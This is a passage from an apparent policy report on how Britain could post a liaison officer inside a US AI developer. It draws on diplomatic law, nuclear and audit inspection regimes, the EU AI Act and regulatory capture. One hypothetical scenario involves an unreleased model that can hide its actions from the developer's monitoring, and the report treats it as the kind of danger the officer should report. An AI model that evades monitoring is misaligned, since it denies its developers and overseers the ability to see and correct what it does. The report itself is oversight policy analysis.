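A lost notebook would be a problem for both sides. The officer could reduce the harm by using codenames, as METR (2026) describes doing to protect confidential information. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and its staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. By default they also avoid naming the developer.

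For everyday work, the best arrangement seems to be for the officer to take notes on paper and use a company computer. Neither side then has to trust the other's electronics very much, and the officer can still leave with the notes.

### Sealing a laptop that both sides have inspected

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) leaves cameras and other equipment at nuclear plants between inspectors' visits, in housings with seals that show whether anyone has opened them. It shares some of this equipment with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, so both agencies need assurance that nobody has tampered with it.

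Britain and the developer could adapt the idea for a laptop that stays in the building. Technicians from both sides would inspect it and remove its camera, microphone and wireless parts. Each side would then put its own numbered seals on the case and any unused ports. Only Britain would hold the key to the encrypted files.

This would let the officer type and store long notes privately, but the officer could not send anything from the laptop, and even a simple repair would need technicians from both sides. Britain would also have to let the company's technicians handle a machine that would later hold British secrets, and a skilled technician might hide something in it.

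A seal would show the developer that nobody had opened the case, but not whether the software or chips already contained a hidden fault. A nuclear camera is also easier to check than a general-purpose computer because it has one narrow job. The effort is probably not worth it for a single officer, but it might make sense for a team that had to analyse a large amount of test data on site.

### Agreeing in advance what may leave

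Every arrangement so far lets the officer leave with some knowledge, so the contract also has to cover the information itself. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation. Britain and the developer could probably manage with three:

- **Free to report:** how the company investigates incidents, who can stop a release, and the officer's own conclusions about risk.
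- **For named readers in London:** test results and plans for using models inside the company.
- **Not to leave the building:** weights, detailed training methods and the layout of security systems.

The officer could no longer prove some conclusions. The developer might also be tempted to move embarrassing test results into the last category, so the contract should guarantee that the officer can always report a serious danger and say that the evidence is being withheld.

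The developer would have to rely on security in London that it does not control. Attackers already target evaluators. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models in March and tried in May to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. A developer could reasonably ask AISI for an outside security audit before sending it anything in the second category.

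It would also have to consider Parliament. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the evidence it had redacted from METR's report on the speed of its research. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

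If a British officer had sent the same evidence to London, the committee could have asked ministers for it instead. The Vienna Convention would not help the developer, because it protects British files from the American authorities, not from Parliament. Ministers could promise to resist such a request, but Parliament could still insist. Anthropic would therefore probably put that evidence in the third category, where the officer could read it but not take a copy to London.

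## Expulsion: who may remove an officer, and on what grounds

Even if Britain and the developer agree carefully on what information may leave the building, the developer may later suspect that the officer has broken the rules. A host state that suspects a diplomat of the same can send the diplomat home without proving anything. A developer would probably like a similar power, but could also use it to remove an officer who had noticed something embarrassing.

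### How a host state removes a diplomat

Under Article 9 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), the host state begins an expulsion by notifying the sending state that a diplomat is persona non grata (an unwelcome person). For embassy staff who are not diplomats, the term is "not acceptable", and the effect is the same. The host can do this at any time, even before the person arrives, and does not have to explain its decision.

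The sending state must then recall the person or end their work at the mission. If it refuses, or does nothing within a reasonable period, the host may refuse to recognise the person as a member of the mission. Under Article 43, a diplomat's function ends when the host notifies the sending state of that refusal.

An expelled diplomat still has time to leave safely, and Article 44 requires the host to help them go, even during a war. The State Department typically sets a deadline, and anyone who stays beyond it loses their privileges and immunities, according to *Privileges and Immunities of Foreign Officials and Diplomatic and Consular Premises*. An expelled British officer would still have immunity for reports they sent to London during the posting.

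The 1963 convention has similar rules for consular officers, and the host state again does not have to give reasons. An officer at the San Francisco consulate would therefore be no harder to expel than a diplomat in Washington.

CCDCOE also considers it lawful for a host to expel diplomats on suspicion alone. It quotes the legal scholar Jean d'Aspremont, who writes that a host may act because of something the sending state did. The United States could thus expel a British officer who had done nothing wrong because it disliked a new British law on AI. Britain would have little legal argument against the expulsion. It has also lost access to the most obvious court for such a case, the International Court of Justice, because the United States withdrew in 2018 from the protocol that let other parties take it there over the Vienna Convention.

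### Why the host gives up prosecution but keeps removal

The United States had itself used that protocol to sue Iran after militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and took its staff hostage. Iran's leaders endorsed the takeover, and Ayatollah Khomeini called the embassy "a centre of espionage and conspiracy".

Iran did not appear in court or offer evidence of spying. The International Court of Justice (1980) nevertheless concluded that such evidence would not have excused Iran, because diplomatic law already provided remedies for spying. Iran could have expelled the people it suspected or, if the abuse was serious enough, broken off relations and closed the embassy, but it had done neither. The court found by thirteen votes to two that Iran had violated its obligations to the United States.

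The court also explained why a host owes no reasons. Abuse of diplomatic status is difficult to prove and sometimes to define, since it may not be clear exactly when lawful reporting becomes espionage or interference. Article 9 lets the host act without settling the matter. The court thought expulsion was bound to work because a diplomat who stayed would soon lose immunity.

The host therefore gives up the power to try a diplomat but can still remove one without a trial. Higgins (1985) observes in *The Abuse of Diplomatic Privileges and Immunities* that reciprocity gives states a reason to keep this bargain.

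A developer could ask for the same bargain as a host state. If immunity prevents it from suing the officer over a leak, it should at least be able to have the officer removed. This seems fair when the developer has no other remedy. But if Britain has agreed to compensate it for leaks, the developer has given up much less than a host state does, and has a weaker claim to an unlimited right of removal.

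### Three ways to lose the officer

Suppose the officer reports to London that an unreleased model can hide its actions from the developer's monitoring. This time the officer has followed every rule, and the report is accurate. The developer, which plans to release the model in three weeks, learns about the report when officials in London start asking questions.

The developer could ask the State Department to expel the officer. The department would have to decide whether this was worth a quarrel with Britain, and it might want to know whether the report was true. Because the decision is the department's, the officer has some protection against an angry company, but none if the US government itself dislikes the report. The White House showed in September 2026 that it was willing to interrupt AISI's access to new models.

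The developer could also act alone and cancel the officer's badge and computer account that afternoon. The officer would still be a consular officer, free to live in San Francisco and meet researchers, but could no longer see what the company was doing about the model. The treaty does not treat this as an expulsion, so Britain could complain only under its contract with the developer. A more careful company might leave the badge working and stop inviting the officer to meetings.

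Finally, Britain can recall the officer at any time. This is the right response if the officer has behaved badly. But if ministers want the developer to build a data centre in Britain, a call from its chief executive could persuade them to bring the officer home early. The recall would look like an ordinary change of staff to everyone else.

| Who acts | What it can do | Result for the officer who reported the problem |
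| --- | --- | --- |
| US government | Expel the officer from the country | The posting ends, and Britain has no real appeal |
| Developer | Cancel the badge and account | The officer stays in San Francisco without access |
| British government | Recall the officer | The posting ends, perhaps with no sign of outside pressure |

### Should the developer have a right to remove?

The developer will always be able to switch off a badge. A contract can only determine when doing so is a breach.

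The best argument for a broad right is that suspicion often comes long before proof. If a training method turns up at a competitor a month after the officer read about it, the developer may need half a year to find out how it got there. It can't reasonably let the officer keep reading in the meantime. If the officer harasses an engineer, the company also has to protect its employee that day, whatever London eventually decides. A company with no right to remove an officer might refuse to host one, or accept one and show them nothing of interest.

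However, a developer that can remove the officer for any reason can remove one for doing the job well. Even if the developer never uses this power, an officer who knows that one alarming report could end the posting may describe a dangerous result as "worth monitoring". A company could also remove the officer three weeks before a release, and would then need to delay the replacement by only three weeks to release the model unobserved. Even a replacement who arrived quickly would not know which engineers to ask.

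Leaks and misconduct justify removing a particular officer quickly, but not leaving Britain without anyone at the developer. Most of the danger comes from letting the company do both at once.

### How states accept or reject inspectors

Weapons inspectors pose a similar problem, since they also visit places where the hosts have secrets. States usually solve it with a list of named inspectors whom the host has accepted.

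*The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974) requires the IAEA to get Iran's consent to each inspector. Iran can object when the agency proposes someone or at any later time, and it need not give a reason. The agency must then propose somebody else. These rules resemble Article 9, except that the agency keeps its right to inspect.

If Iran's repeated refusal of inspectors would impede inspections, the agreement also lets the agency's Director General refer the matter to its Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states, for "appropriate action". Either side can take most disputes to a panel of three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. But each side has thirty days to name an arbitrator, and those two have another thirty to choose a third, so forming the panel could take two months.

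The Chemical Weapons Convention has more detailed rules. Its inspectorate sends each member state a list of proposed inspectors, and any the state does not reject in writing within thirty days are considered accepted. A state can also object to an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after thirty days. Once the inspectorate has notified a state of a particular inspection, the state may not try to remove anyone from that team. If a state's refusals leave too few inspectors, the head of the inspectorate refers the problem to the organisation's Executive Council.

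The rule about notified inspections is particularly useful for AI because it stops a host from rejecting an inspector as soon as it learns what the inspector is coming to see.

### Iran's removal of experienced inspectors in 2023

On 16 September 2023 Iran told the IAEA that it was withdrawing its approval of several experienced inspectors, as it had recently done with another. Grossi (2023), the agency's Director General, wrote in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* that Iran had now removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. The inspectors had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology", which can turn uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material. Grossi condemned the decision as disproportionate and unprecedented, but conceded that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

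Iran had not accused the inspectors of doing anything wrong. Its foreign ministry called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Dawn (2023) reported that, according to a diplomat in Vienna, Iran had removed all the French and German inspectors and there had been no American or British ones to remove. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, later referred to inspectors from three European countries. The two accounts do not quite match, but in both of them Iran chose which inspectors to remove by nationality.

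The agency invoked the clause on obstruction. On 31 October Grossi wrote to Eslami that the removals risked impeding inspections, and asked Iran to reconsider. Eslami replied that Iran was within its rights and that the agency's argument had no legal basis, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). He also offered to explore ways of meeting the request.

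Iran could point to the number of inspectors it still allowed, which Eslami put at 120 in December, as Iran International reported. A few weeks earlier, Grossi had called the loss of inspectors a "very serious blow" to the agency's work, according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023). Both could be right, because having many inspectors is little help if those who understand enrichment best are no longer among them.

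In June 2024, almost nine months after the removals, the Board called on Iran to reverse the decision. Eslami replied that month that Iran's position would "remain as it is", according to a second IAEA report with the same title, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In November 2024, fourteen months after the removals, Grossi told the Board that Iran had agreed to consider four additional experienced inspectors (IAEA, 2024).

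In June 2025 the Board formally found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations because of undeclared nuclear material and activities, not because of the inspectors. The next day Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States later joined the attacks. The agency withdrew all its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement in September to restart inspections lasted about ten weeks, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). By November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed sites, and the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power plant, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

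This collapse followed military attacks and shouldn't be blamed on the 2023 removals, but the removals do show how a host can weaken an inspection regime while obeying its rules. A developer with an unrestricted right of removal could do more damage with less effort, because Britain would have only one officer, whereas Iran had to remove several people to cut the agency's core group by a third.

Some researchers want an AI inspectorate modelled on the nuclear one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency that would certify each country's AI regulation and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. If turning inspectors away meant losing its certificate, a country would have a strong reason to let them in. The threat would probably work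 less well on the United States, whose companies design most of those chips.

### Testing limits on removal

Britain could ask the developer to accept limits on its right to remove the officer. Each proposed limit should be tested against two cases, the honest officer who reported the model's hidden behaviour and a dishonest one who is copying training methods for a competitor. A good limit lets the developer remove the dishonest officer quickly without making it easy to silence the honest one.

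Requiring the developer to give reasons is the least demanding limit, but it achieves little on its own. Iran gave its reason publicly, which did not help the agency because the agreement did not rule out any reasons. The contract should therefore list the permitted grounds, such as unauthorized disclosure, a security breach or misconduct toward staff. It should also exclude some grounds, above all the content of an accurate report and anything the British government has said or done. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce already lists some grounds for refusing an evaluator, so the idea should not seem strange to a developer.

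An angry developer could still accuse the honest officer of a leak that never happened. But it would have to make a specific false accusation in writing to a foreign government, and its lawyers would probably object. The developer should not have to prove its case before acting, though, because a company that has just discovered a leak faces the same difficulty the court described in proving espionage.

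A neutral reviewer could check the accusation afterwards. A panel like the one in Iran's agreement would be too slow, since the model could be on sale before anyone had chosen the third arbitrator. Britain and the developer should instead name one person in advance, perhaps a retired judge with a security clearance, who would have to decide within ten days. The reviewer would need the developer's computer logs and might need the officer's reports. Those reports are inviolable, so Britain would have to choose between showing them and defending its officer without them.

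Even after a favourable ruling, engineers are unlikely to confide in an officer whom their employer recently accused of theft. The contract should therefore attach a further consequence to an unjustified removal. For example, the developer might need the reviewer's approval for any other removal during the following year.

A guaranteed replacement protects Britain more than it protects the officer. The nuclear agency has a right to propose alternatives, but Iran's long delay shows that this right achieves little without a deadline. A new British officer would also need a visa and recognition from the State Department, which could easily take longer than three weeks. To avoid the delay, Britain should have a deputy approved by both the developer and the US government from the start. The deputy would take over, with the same access, on the day the officer is removed.

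With a deputy in place, the developer would gain much less from removing the honest officer, because the deputy would take over having already read the report. The officer could still lose the posting, and might still hesitate before writing another report. Britain would also have to pay for two people and persuade the developer to vet both.

If a cap had limited Iran to removing one inspector a year without cause, most of the nuclear agency's core group would have stayed. A cap would protect a single officer much less, because the developer needs to remove only one person. It is more useful if the officer has a deputy, since it stops the developer from removing both in the same week. The cap would need an exception for serious misconduct, and the reviewer would have to check that the developer did not misuse it.

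Britain could also borrow the chemical inspectors' rule about notified inspections. Once an officer had asked a written question about a particular model, the developer could not remove the officer without cause until it had answered. This protection could expire after thirty days, so that an officer could not stay indefinitely by continuing to ask questions.

If Britain could get only one of these terms, it should ask for the deputy, which works even if the developer's accusation is false and the reviewer is slow. With all of them, a removal would go like this:

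1. The developer suspends the officer's access immediately and gives London a written reason from the agreed list.
2. The deputy takes over the desk the same day.
3. The reviewer decides within ten days whether the reason was genuine.
4. If it was, Britain recalls the officer and appoints a new deputy. If it was not, the officer may return, and the developer needs the reviewer's approval for any other removal that year.

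The dishonest officer would lose access within minutes. The honest one might be away for ten days, but the deputy would still have most of the three weeks before the release to ask what the developer was doing about the model.

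## Reciprocity between states, and what could replace it with companies

A contract that provides for a deputy and a neutral reviewer protects the officer only if the developer honours it, and a developer that would lose nothing by breaking it may do so. States have a similar problem with each other because no police force can make a host respect an embassy, but nearly every host respects them anyway.

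### Equal treatment and permitted retaliation

States respect the rules protecting diplomats mainly because of reciprocity. Denza describes a state's diplomats abroad as "in a sense hostages", and other states may penalize them if their government places even a minor restriction on foreign diplomats.

Article 47 of the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* regulates some of this retaliation. A host may not discriminate between states when it applies the convention, with two exceptions. It may apply a rule restrictively to a state that applies the same rule restrictively to the host's mission. Two states may also treat each other better than the convention requires, by custom or agreement.

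The first exception covers only restrictions that the rule itself allows, as the International Law Commission explained in its 1958 commentary. For example, Article 11 lets a host keep a foreign mission to a reasonable size. If Britain used it to keep the American embassy in London small, the United States could do the same to the British embassy in Washington. But if Britain arrested an American diplomat, that would break the convention, and Article 47 would not let the United States arrest a British one.

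*Codification Treaties and Provisions on Reciprocity, Non-Discrimination or Retaliation* (Briggs, 1962) reports that the exception for retaliation was unpopular. A member of the commission that drafted it later called it "the worst paragraph in the Vienna Convention". The commission added the exception in 1958, after the United States complained that an earlier draft would make hosts treat all missions alike, however the states that sent them behaved. By 1960 the commission had doubts about it. At the Vienna conference, delegates from eight states spoke for deleting the exception, and only those from the United States, Italy and Vietnam spoke for keeping it. The conference kept it by 30 votes to 20, with 19 abstentions.

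Briggs objected that the clause lets each state decide for itself whether another is being restrictive, and then change its own conduct in response. The 1963 conference on consular relations adopted the same clause anyway, so the clause would also cover an officer at the San Francisco consulate.

### The expulsions of March 2018

On 4 March 2018, someone in Salisbury used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. Ten days later Prime Minister Theresa May told the House of Commons that Britain would expel 23 Russian diplomats, whom she described as undeclared intelligence officers. On 17 March Russia expelled 23 British diplomats. It also closed the British consulate general in St Petersburg and ended the British Council's work in Russia.

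On 26 March the United States joined in by expelling 60 Russian officials and closing the Russian consulate in Seattle. Three days later Russia expelled 60 Americans and closed the American consulate in St Petersburg.

All these expulsions were lawful, since a host state needs no reason to expel a diplomat. Britain must have expected to lose about as many people as it expelled, and decided the expulsions were worth it. Reciprocity made the consequences fairly predictable, though it did not prevent the quarrel, and the expelled diplomats on both sides went home without a trial.

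If the United States expelled the British officer in San Francisco, Britain could expel an American diplomat from London the next day, but it would have nobody to expel if the developer cancelled the officer's badge.

### A simple model of reciprocity

Economists model this kind of incentive as a repeated game, in which the same parties deal with each other over many periods. In such a model, a host that breaks the rules, perhaps by seizing an officer's laptop, gains *g* once but loses *c* in every later period because the other state treats the host's diplomats worse.

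The host cares less about later losses than about an immediate gain. Its discount factor, *d*, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a loss in the next period matters to it now. A loss of *c* in the next period counts as *dc*, one in the period after that as *d²c*, and so on. The whole series adds up to *dc*/(1 − *d*), so the host complies if

*g* ≤ *dc*/(1 − *d*).

Rearranging gives *d* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *c*). With illustrative values of *g* = 3 and *c* = 1, the host complies if *d* is at least 0.75. A government that expects to lose power next month may have a much lower *d* and so break the rules.

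The model assumes that retaliation lasts forever and that the other state always notices the breach. The table shows the effect of relaxing these assumptions one at a time, again with illustrative numbers.

| What follows a breach that gains 3 | Lowest *d* at which the host complies |
| --- | --- |
| A loss of 1 in every later period | 0.75 |
| A loss of 1 in each of the next four periods | About 0.89 |
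| A loss of 1 in each of the next three periods | None below 1 |
| A lasting loss of 1 per period, but only a one-in-four chance of detection | About 0.92 |
| No loss | None |

The last row shows a developer's starting position. The developer might gain a good deal by hiding an alarming test result from the British officer until after a launch. Because it has no diplomats in London, diplomatic reciprocity gives it a *c* of zero, and patience makes no difference. Violations are also harder to detect than they are between states. Britain would know at once if the United States arrested its officer, but might never learn that a developer had left a document out of a folder.

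AISI finds vulnerabilities in developers' models, and could stop looking for them if a company deceived a British officer. The company could probably manage without that help, though, so Britain would want a stronger penalty. The most obvious candidate is loss of access to a market.

### American audit inspectors in China

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, including firms in more than 50 foreign jurisdictions. For years it could not properly inspect firms in China. Executives there risked long prison terms under Chinese law for sharing audit papers with foreign regulators, according to Compliance Week. A 2013 agreement seemed to bring only limited access. Even after another American warning in late 2018, the board listed nearly 250 companies and other issuers whose auditors resisted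 inspection, almost all of them in China or Hong Kong.

In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If a foreign government obstructed inspections for three years in a row, the companies whose auditors the board could not inspect would lose the right to trade on American markets. The first year to count was 2021. In August 2022 China signed an agreement, which the PCAOB (2022) says met its three conditions for complete access:

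1. Inspectors alone choose which firms and audits to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
2. They see complete audit papers and can keep what they need.
3. They can interview and take testimony from anyone who worked on the audits.

To test the agreement, the board sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect two firms, KPMG Huazhen from mainland China and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They examined eight audits, deliberately choosing kinds that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned enterprises. The board reported that the Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing, and in December 2022 it withdrew its finding of obstruction. That month, Congress shortened the deadline from three years to two, so any new obstruction would lead to a trading ban sooner.

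In May 2023 the PCAOB announced that its inspectors had found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers. In each, the board's staff believed the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its work. That does not mean the companies' accounts were false, and the board said the results resembled those of first inspections elsewhere. But the earlier lack of access had clearly hidden a lot of poor auditing. In November 2023 the board fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*.

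Some American politicians doubt that the access is complete. In a July 2025 letter, Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar complained that the agreement lets the Chinese government control access to auditors and withhold some categories of information (Office of Senator Rick Scott, 2025). They cited no document that inspectors had requested and not received. In February 2026 Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told senators that Chinese auditors would be "one of the main issues" for the board's new members (Bloomberg Tax, *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins*, 2026). *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reported that they would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement.

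The agreement has nevertheless lasted. In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched an inspection in Shanghai and met senior regulators in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes the trip as the first to mainland China by a head of the American board.

In the model's terms, Congress raised *c* from almost nothing to a large value. The cost fell first on the auditors' clients, more than 200 Chinese companies by Scott and Moolenaar's count. This gave China's government a reason to change its position, and it began passing on the board's requests for documents in April 2022, four months before it signed an agreement. The board can reopen its finding at any time, so the cost remained after inspectors got in.

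Britain could adopt the three conditions almost word for word. Its officer would choose what to ask about, see complete documents and speak to anyone involved. The Apollo Research assessors embedded at OpenAI lack the third condition, because they can speak freely only to employees on an approved list.

Britain would find it much harder to make the same threat. Chinese companies could not easily replace American investors, whereas an American developer could probably manage without British customers for a while. Britain might also have to persuade the US government, as the American board had to persuade Beijing. The US government is unlikely to relax a national security order to protect a developer's sales in Britain.

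### American drug inspectors abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar leverage over individual factories. It cannot enter a plant in India without permission, but American law lets it block imports of drugs from a factory that refuses or delays an inspection. More than 4,000 establishments made drugs for the American market, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress. In March 2021, 73 percent of the sites making active ingredients and 52 percent of those making finished drugs were overseas.

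Making sales conditional on inspection suits an AI developer better than reciprocity between states in one respect, because the company that refuses an inspector loses the sales. A factory owner therefore has a direct reason to admit inspectors, whether or not its government is under enough pressure to give way.

Detection is the weak point. The FDA inspected only 11 percent of foreign manufacturing facilities in 2010 and 21 percent in 2016, and the share then fell, according to Claims Journal (2019). Inspections in the United States are almost always unannounced, but the FDA has generally given foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Official Highlights Foreign Drug Manufacturing Oversight Challenges Faced by FDA*. That gives a factory time to fix or hide many problems. Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, called the notice a trade-off,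 because announced inspections are more efficient.

The FDA nearly stopped foreign inspections during the pandemic. It carried out three between March and 1 October 2020, compared with more than 600 over the same months in each of the previous two years, according to Packaging World's *GAO Makes Recommendations to Improve FDA Foreign Inspection Program*.

The FDA has since tried unannounced foreign inspections and independent interpreters in two pilot programmes, according to a later GAO report. It also still uses inspection reports from foreign regulators it trusts. Staffing remains difficult. By June 2024 the agency had filled 18 of 21 posts for dedicated foreign drug inspectors, up from 10 of 20 in November 2021, but vacancies in its general pool had risen from 9 to 16 percent, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *A Shortage of Inspectors Curtailing FDA Inspections*.

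For Britain, these problems strengthen the case for a resident officer. An officer who is in the building every day doesn't have to announce a visit and is more likely to notice that something is missing. But the threat of a sales ban, even in a large market, would deter a developer only if the officer could detect breaches.

Britain could also rely on CAISI's findings, as the FDA relies on regulators it trusts. This would cost far less than posting an officer, but Britain would depend on what the US government chose to share. Avoiding that dependence is one reason to want an officer.

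### Europe's leverage under the AI Act

The European Union has already tied access to its market to openness about AI models. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever they are based. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents and information from a company. If these are not enough to establish whether the company has complied, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the European market as a whole.

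To evaluate a model, the Commission can require access to it through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 93, it can then ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A company that refuses access or gives misleading information can be fined up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The duties on new models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to investigate and fine took effect on 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to make models already on the market in August 2025 comply.

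Three percent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue, and a developer racing a competitor might be willing to pay that to launch on time. A fine is also a single loss, whereas the loss in the model's basic case continues indefinitely. The threat of losing the European market is a stronger deterrent, if the company believes the Commission would go that far.

Threatening to bar a developer's model from the EU might not give European governments much leverage, because European customers would lose the model too. Companies can also withhold products before a government acts. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a multimodal version of its Llama model in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. A government that uses access to its market as leverage has to consider whether its own customers would lose more than the company.

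The Act gives no one the right to station an officer at a developer. It also largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and may not cover a developer's early internal use of a model. A resident officer would most want to see these stages. Still, the Commission could offer to accept a resident expert's findings instead of making some of its formal requests. A developer might prefer working with one well-informed person on site to answering many letters from the Commission.

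RUSI's remark about the AI Office suggests that that expert might struggle to get people to talk. A liaison officer from France or Germany would do better to stay separate from the AI Office, though the developer might not believe the two were separate.

Britain is outside the EU, so it cannot use these powers. It could pass a similar law for its own smaller market, or make hosting an officer a condition of large government contracts. The second option is quicker and probably less provocative, but it would work only on developers that wanted the contracts, and only if ministers were willing to cancel one.

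### Exchanging officers between states that host developers

Reciprocity could survive among the few states that have developers of their own. The United States has OpenAI and Anthropic, Britain has Google DeepMind, France has Mistral, and China has several, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Two of these states could agree to exchange liaison officers. If the United States then cut off the British officer's access in San Francisco, Britain could do the same to the American officer at Google DeepMind.

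Article 47 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations allows states to agree to treat each other's diplomats more favourably than the Convention requires. The International Law Commission thought it "only natural" that a state could make extra privileges conditional on getting the same in return.

However, the United States would have less to lose than its partners. Washington can already put pressure on Google DeepMind's American parent company, and American officials would probably learn less from Mistral than French officials would from OpenAI. In the model, the United States would have a small *c* and its partners a large one, so the partners would have more reason to keep the bargain. Britain could try to even this out by adding something else that Washington values, such as AISI's test results, to the agreement.

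China and the United States have a more even balance, since each would learn about companies that it cannot easily observe. They also have the most reason to suspect each other's officers of spying. In July 2026 a US congressional commission visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, its first such trip in seven years. It met government officials, think-tank experts and business representatives, but some of the leading technology companies would not meet it, according to *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026). The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, said of the refusals, "that is itself a data point". The visitors had arrived while the United States was accusing Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. Companies that refused to meet the commission seem unlikely to host an American official any time soon.

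An exchange of officers also works better against governments than against companies. Suppose OpenAI hides a document from the British officer without the US government's knowledge. Britain could restrict the American officer in London, but OpenAI would lose nothing unless the US government then pressured it. The agreement should therefore require each government to investigate complaints about its own developers and to use whatever legal powers it has over them.

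Most states host no frontier developer, so they cannot offer a place at one in exchange. Some have other leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to make the most advanced chips, and a country with cheap electricity may have data centres that a developer wants to use. A group of smaller states could also share one officer and offer the developer access to their combined market. Article 6 of the convention lets several states accredit the same ambassador, but it does not mention junior diplomats, so the host would have to agree to a shared officer. The group would also have to decide whose questions the officer asks first.

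### Would a host have to admit its rivals' officers?

If the United States accepted a British officer for San Francisco, China could ask to send one too. China already has a consulate general there, so it would not need to open a new office. It could argue that Article 47 and its consular counterpart forbid the United States from treating the two countries differently.

China would have a point about official status, because under Article 11 the State Department could not accept AI attachés from other countries while refusing them from China as a category. The department could still reject each person China proposed, or rely on the exception for retaliation if China had refused American officers of the same kind.

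The argument is much weaker for any privileges that Britain negotiated separately. A ban on discrimination does not necessarily entitle a state to everything that the best-treated state receives, which is what a most-favoured-nation clause promises. The International Law Commission's *Draft Article on Most Favoured Nation Clauses* (1978) uses Article 47 to illustrate the difference. Briggs recounts that Norway had made a similar point in 1961, saying that a less-favoured state could object only if its treatment fell below what the convention required.

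Britain and the United States should therefore put the posting in a written agreement that depends on reciprocal treatment, so it clearly falls under the exception for better treatment. The State Department would also need to check its older consular treaties, because some such treaties contain most-favoured-nation clauses.

Even if China placed an accredited officer in San Francisco, a developer could give a British officer a desk and refuse to let the Chinese officer into its offices.

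## Keeping resident officers independent of the company they watch

A British officer stationed at the developer will rely on its staff for almost everything worth reporting to London. After a year, some of them will be the officer's friends, and one may suggest that the officer apply for a job there. Even if nobody offers a bribe, the officer may start to describe the company's problems the way its staff do.

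### How an observer becomes an advocate

Envoys can grow so sympathetic to their host country that they start to argue its case in the embassy's reports. Diplomats call this "clientitis". The equivalent in domestic regulation is regulatory capture, which GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) defines as a regulator serving private interests at the public's expense because of the interested parties' actions. GAO lists several causes. Regulators may depend on a company for specialised knowledge and be unable to view it sceptically. They may come to share the outlook of the people they meet every day, and avoid decisions that would damage those relationships. They may also hope to work for the company later.

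Suppose a liaison officer reads an alarming test result, and a trusted engineer explains over lunch that the test was badly designed. The engineer may well be right. A bank examiner with similar doubts could demand the data and have a colleague repeat the analysis, but the liaison officer can only ask, and asking too often could damage the relationship. So the officer tells officials in London that the result is probably an error. The officer is being honest, but is passing on the company's explanation as a British official's assessment.

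### What diplomatic practice offers

Foreign ministries usually move their diplomats every few years, which limits how attached a diplomat can become to one place. The Vienna Convention does not require these moves. Diplomats also report to a ministry at home, which pays them and decides their next job.

Article 42 of the convention bars a diplomat from practising any professional or commercial activity in the host state for personal profit. The 1963 convention has a similar rule for career consular officers. The developer therefore could not pay the officer to advise it on British regulation at weekends. But owning the developer's shares is probably not a commercial activity, and neither convention bars the officer from taking a job with the developer after the posting. Britain should make its own rule against officers owning the shares. US Treasury rules already bar bank examiners from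 owning securities in any commercial bank without a waiver.

There is little evidence that these safeguards work. States have long used them, but the reports that would reveal a diplomat's bias are usually secret, and studies comparing long tours with short ones are hard to find. Diplomats also face less temptation than a liaison officer would. A host state rarely offers a foreign diplomat a second career, whereas a developer can offer the officer a well-paid one. Government inspectors who work inside companies in their own countries are a closer comparison.

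### Examiners who work inside banks

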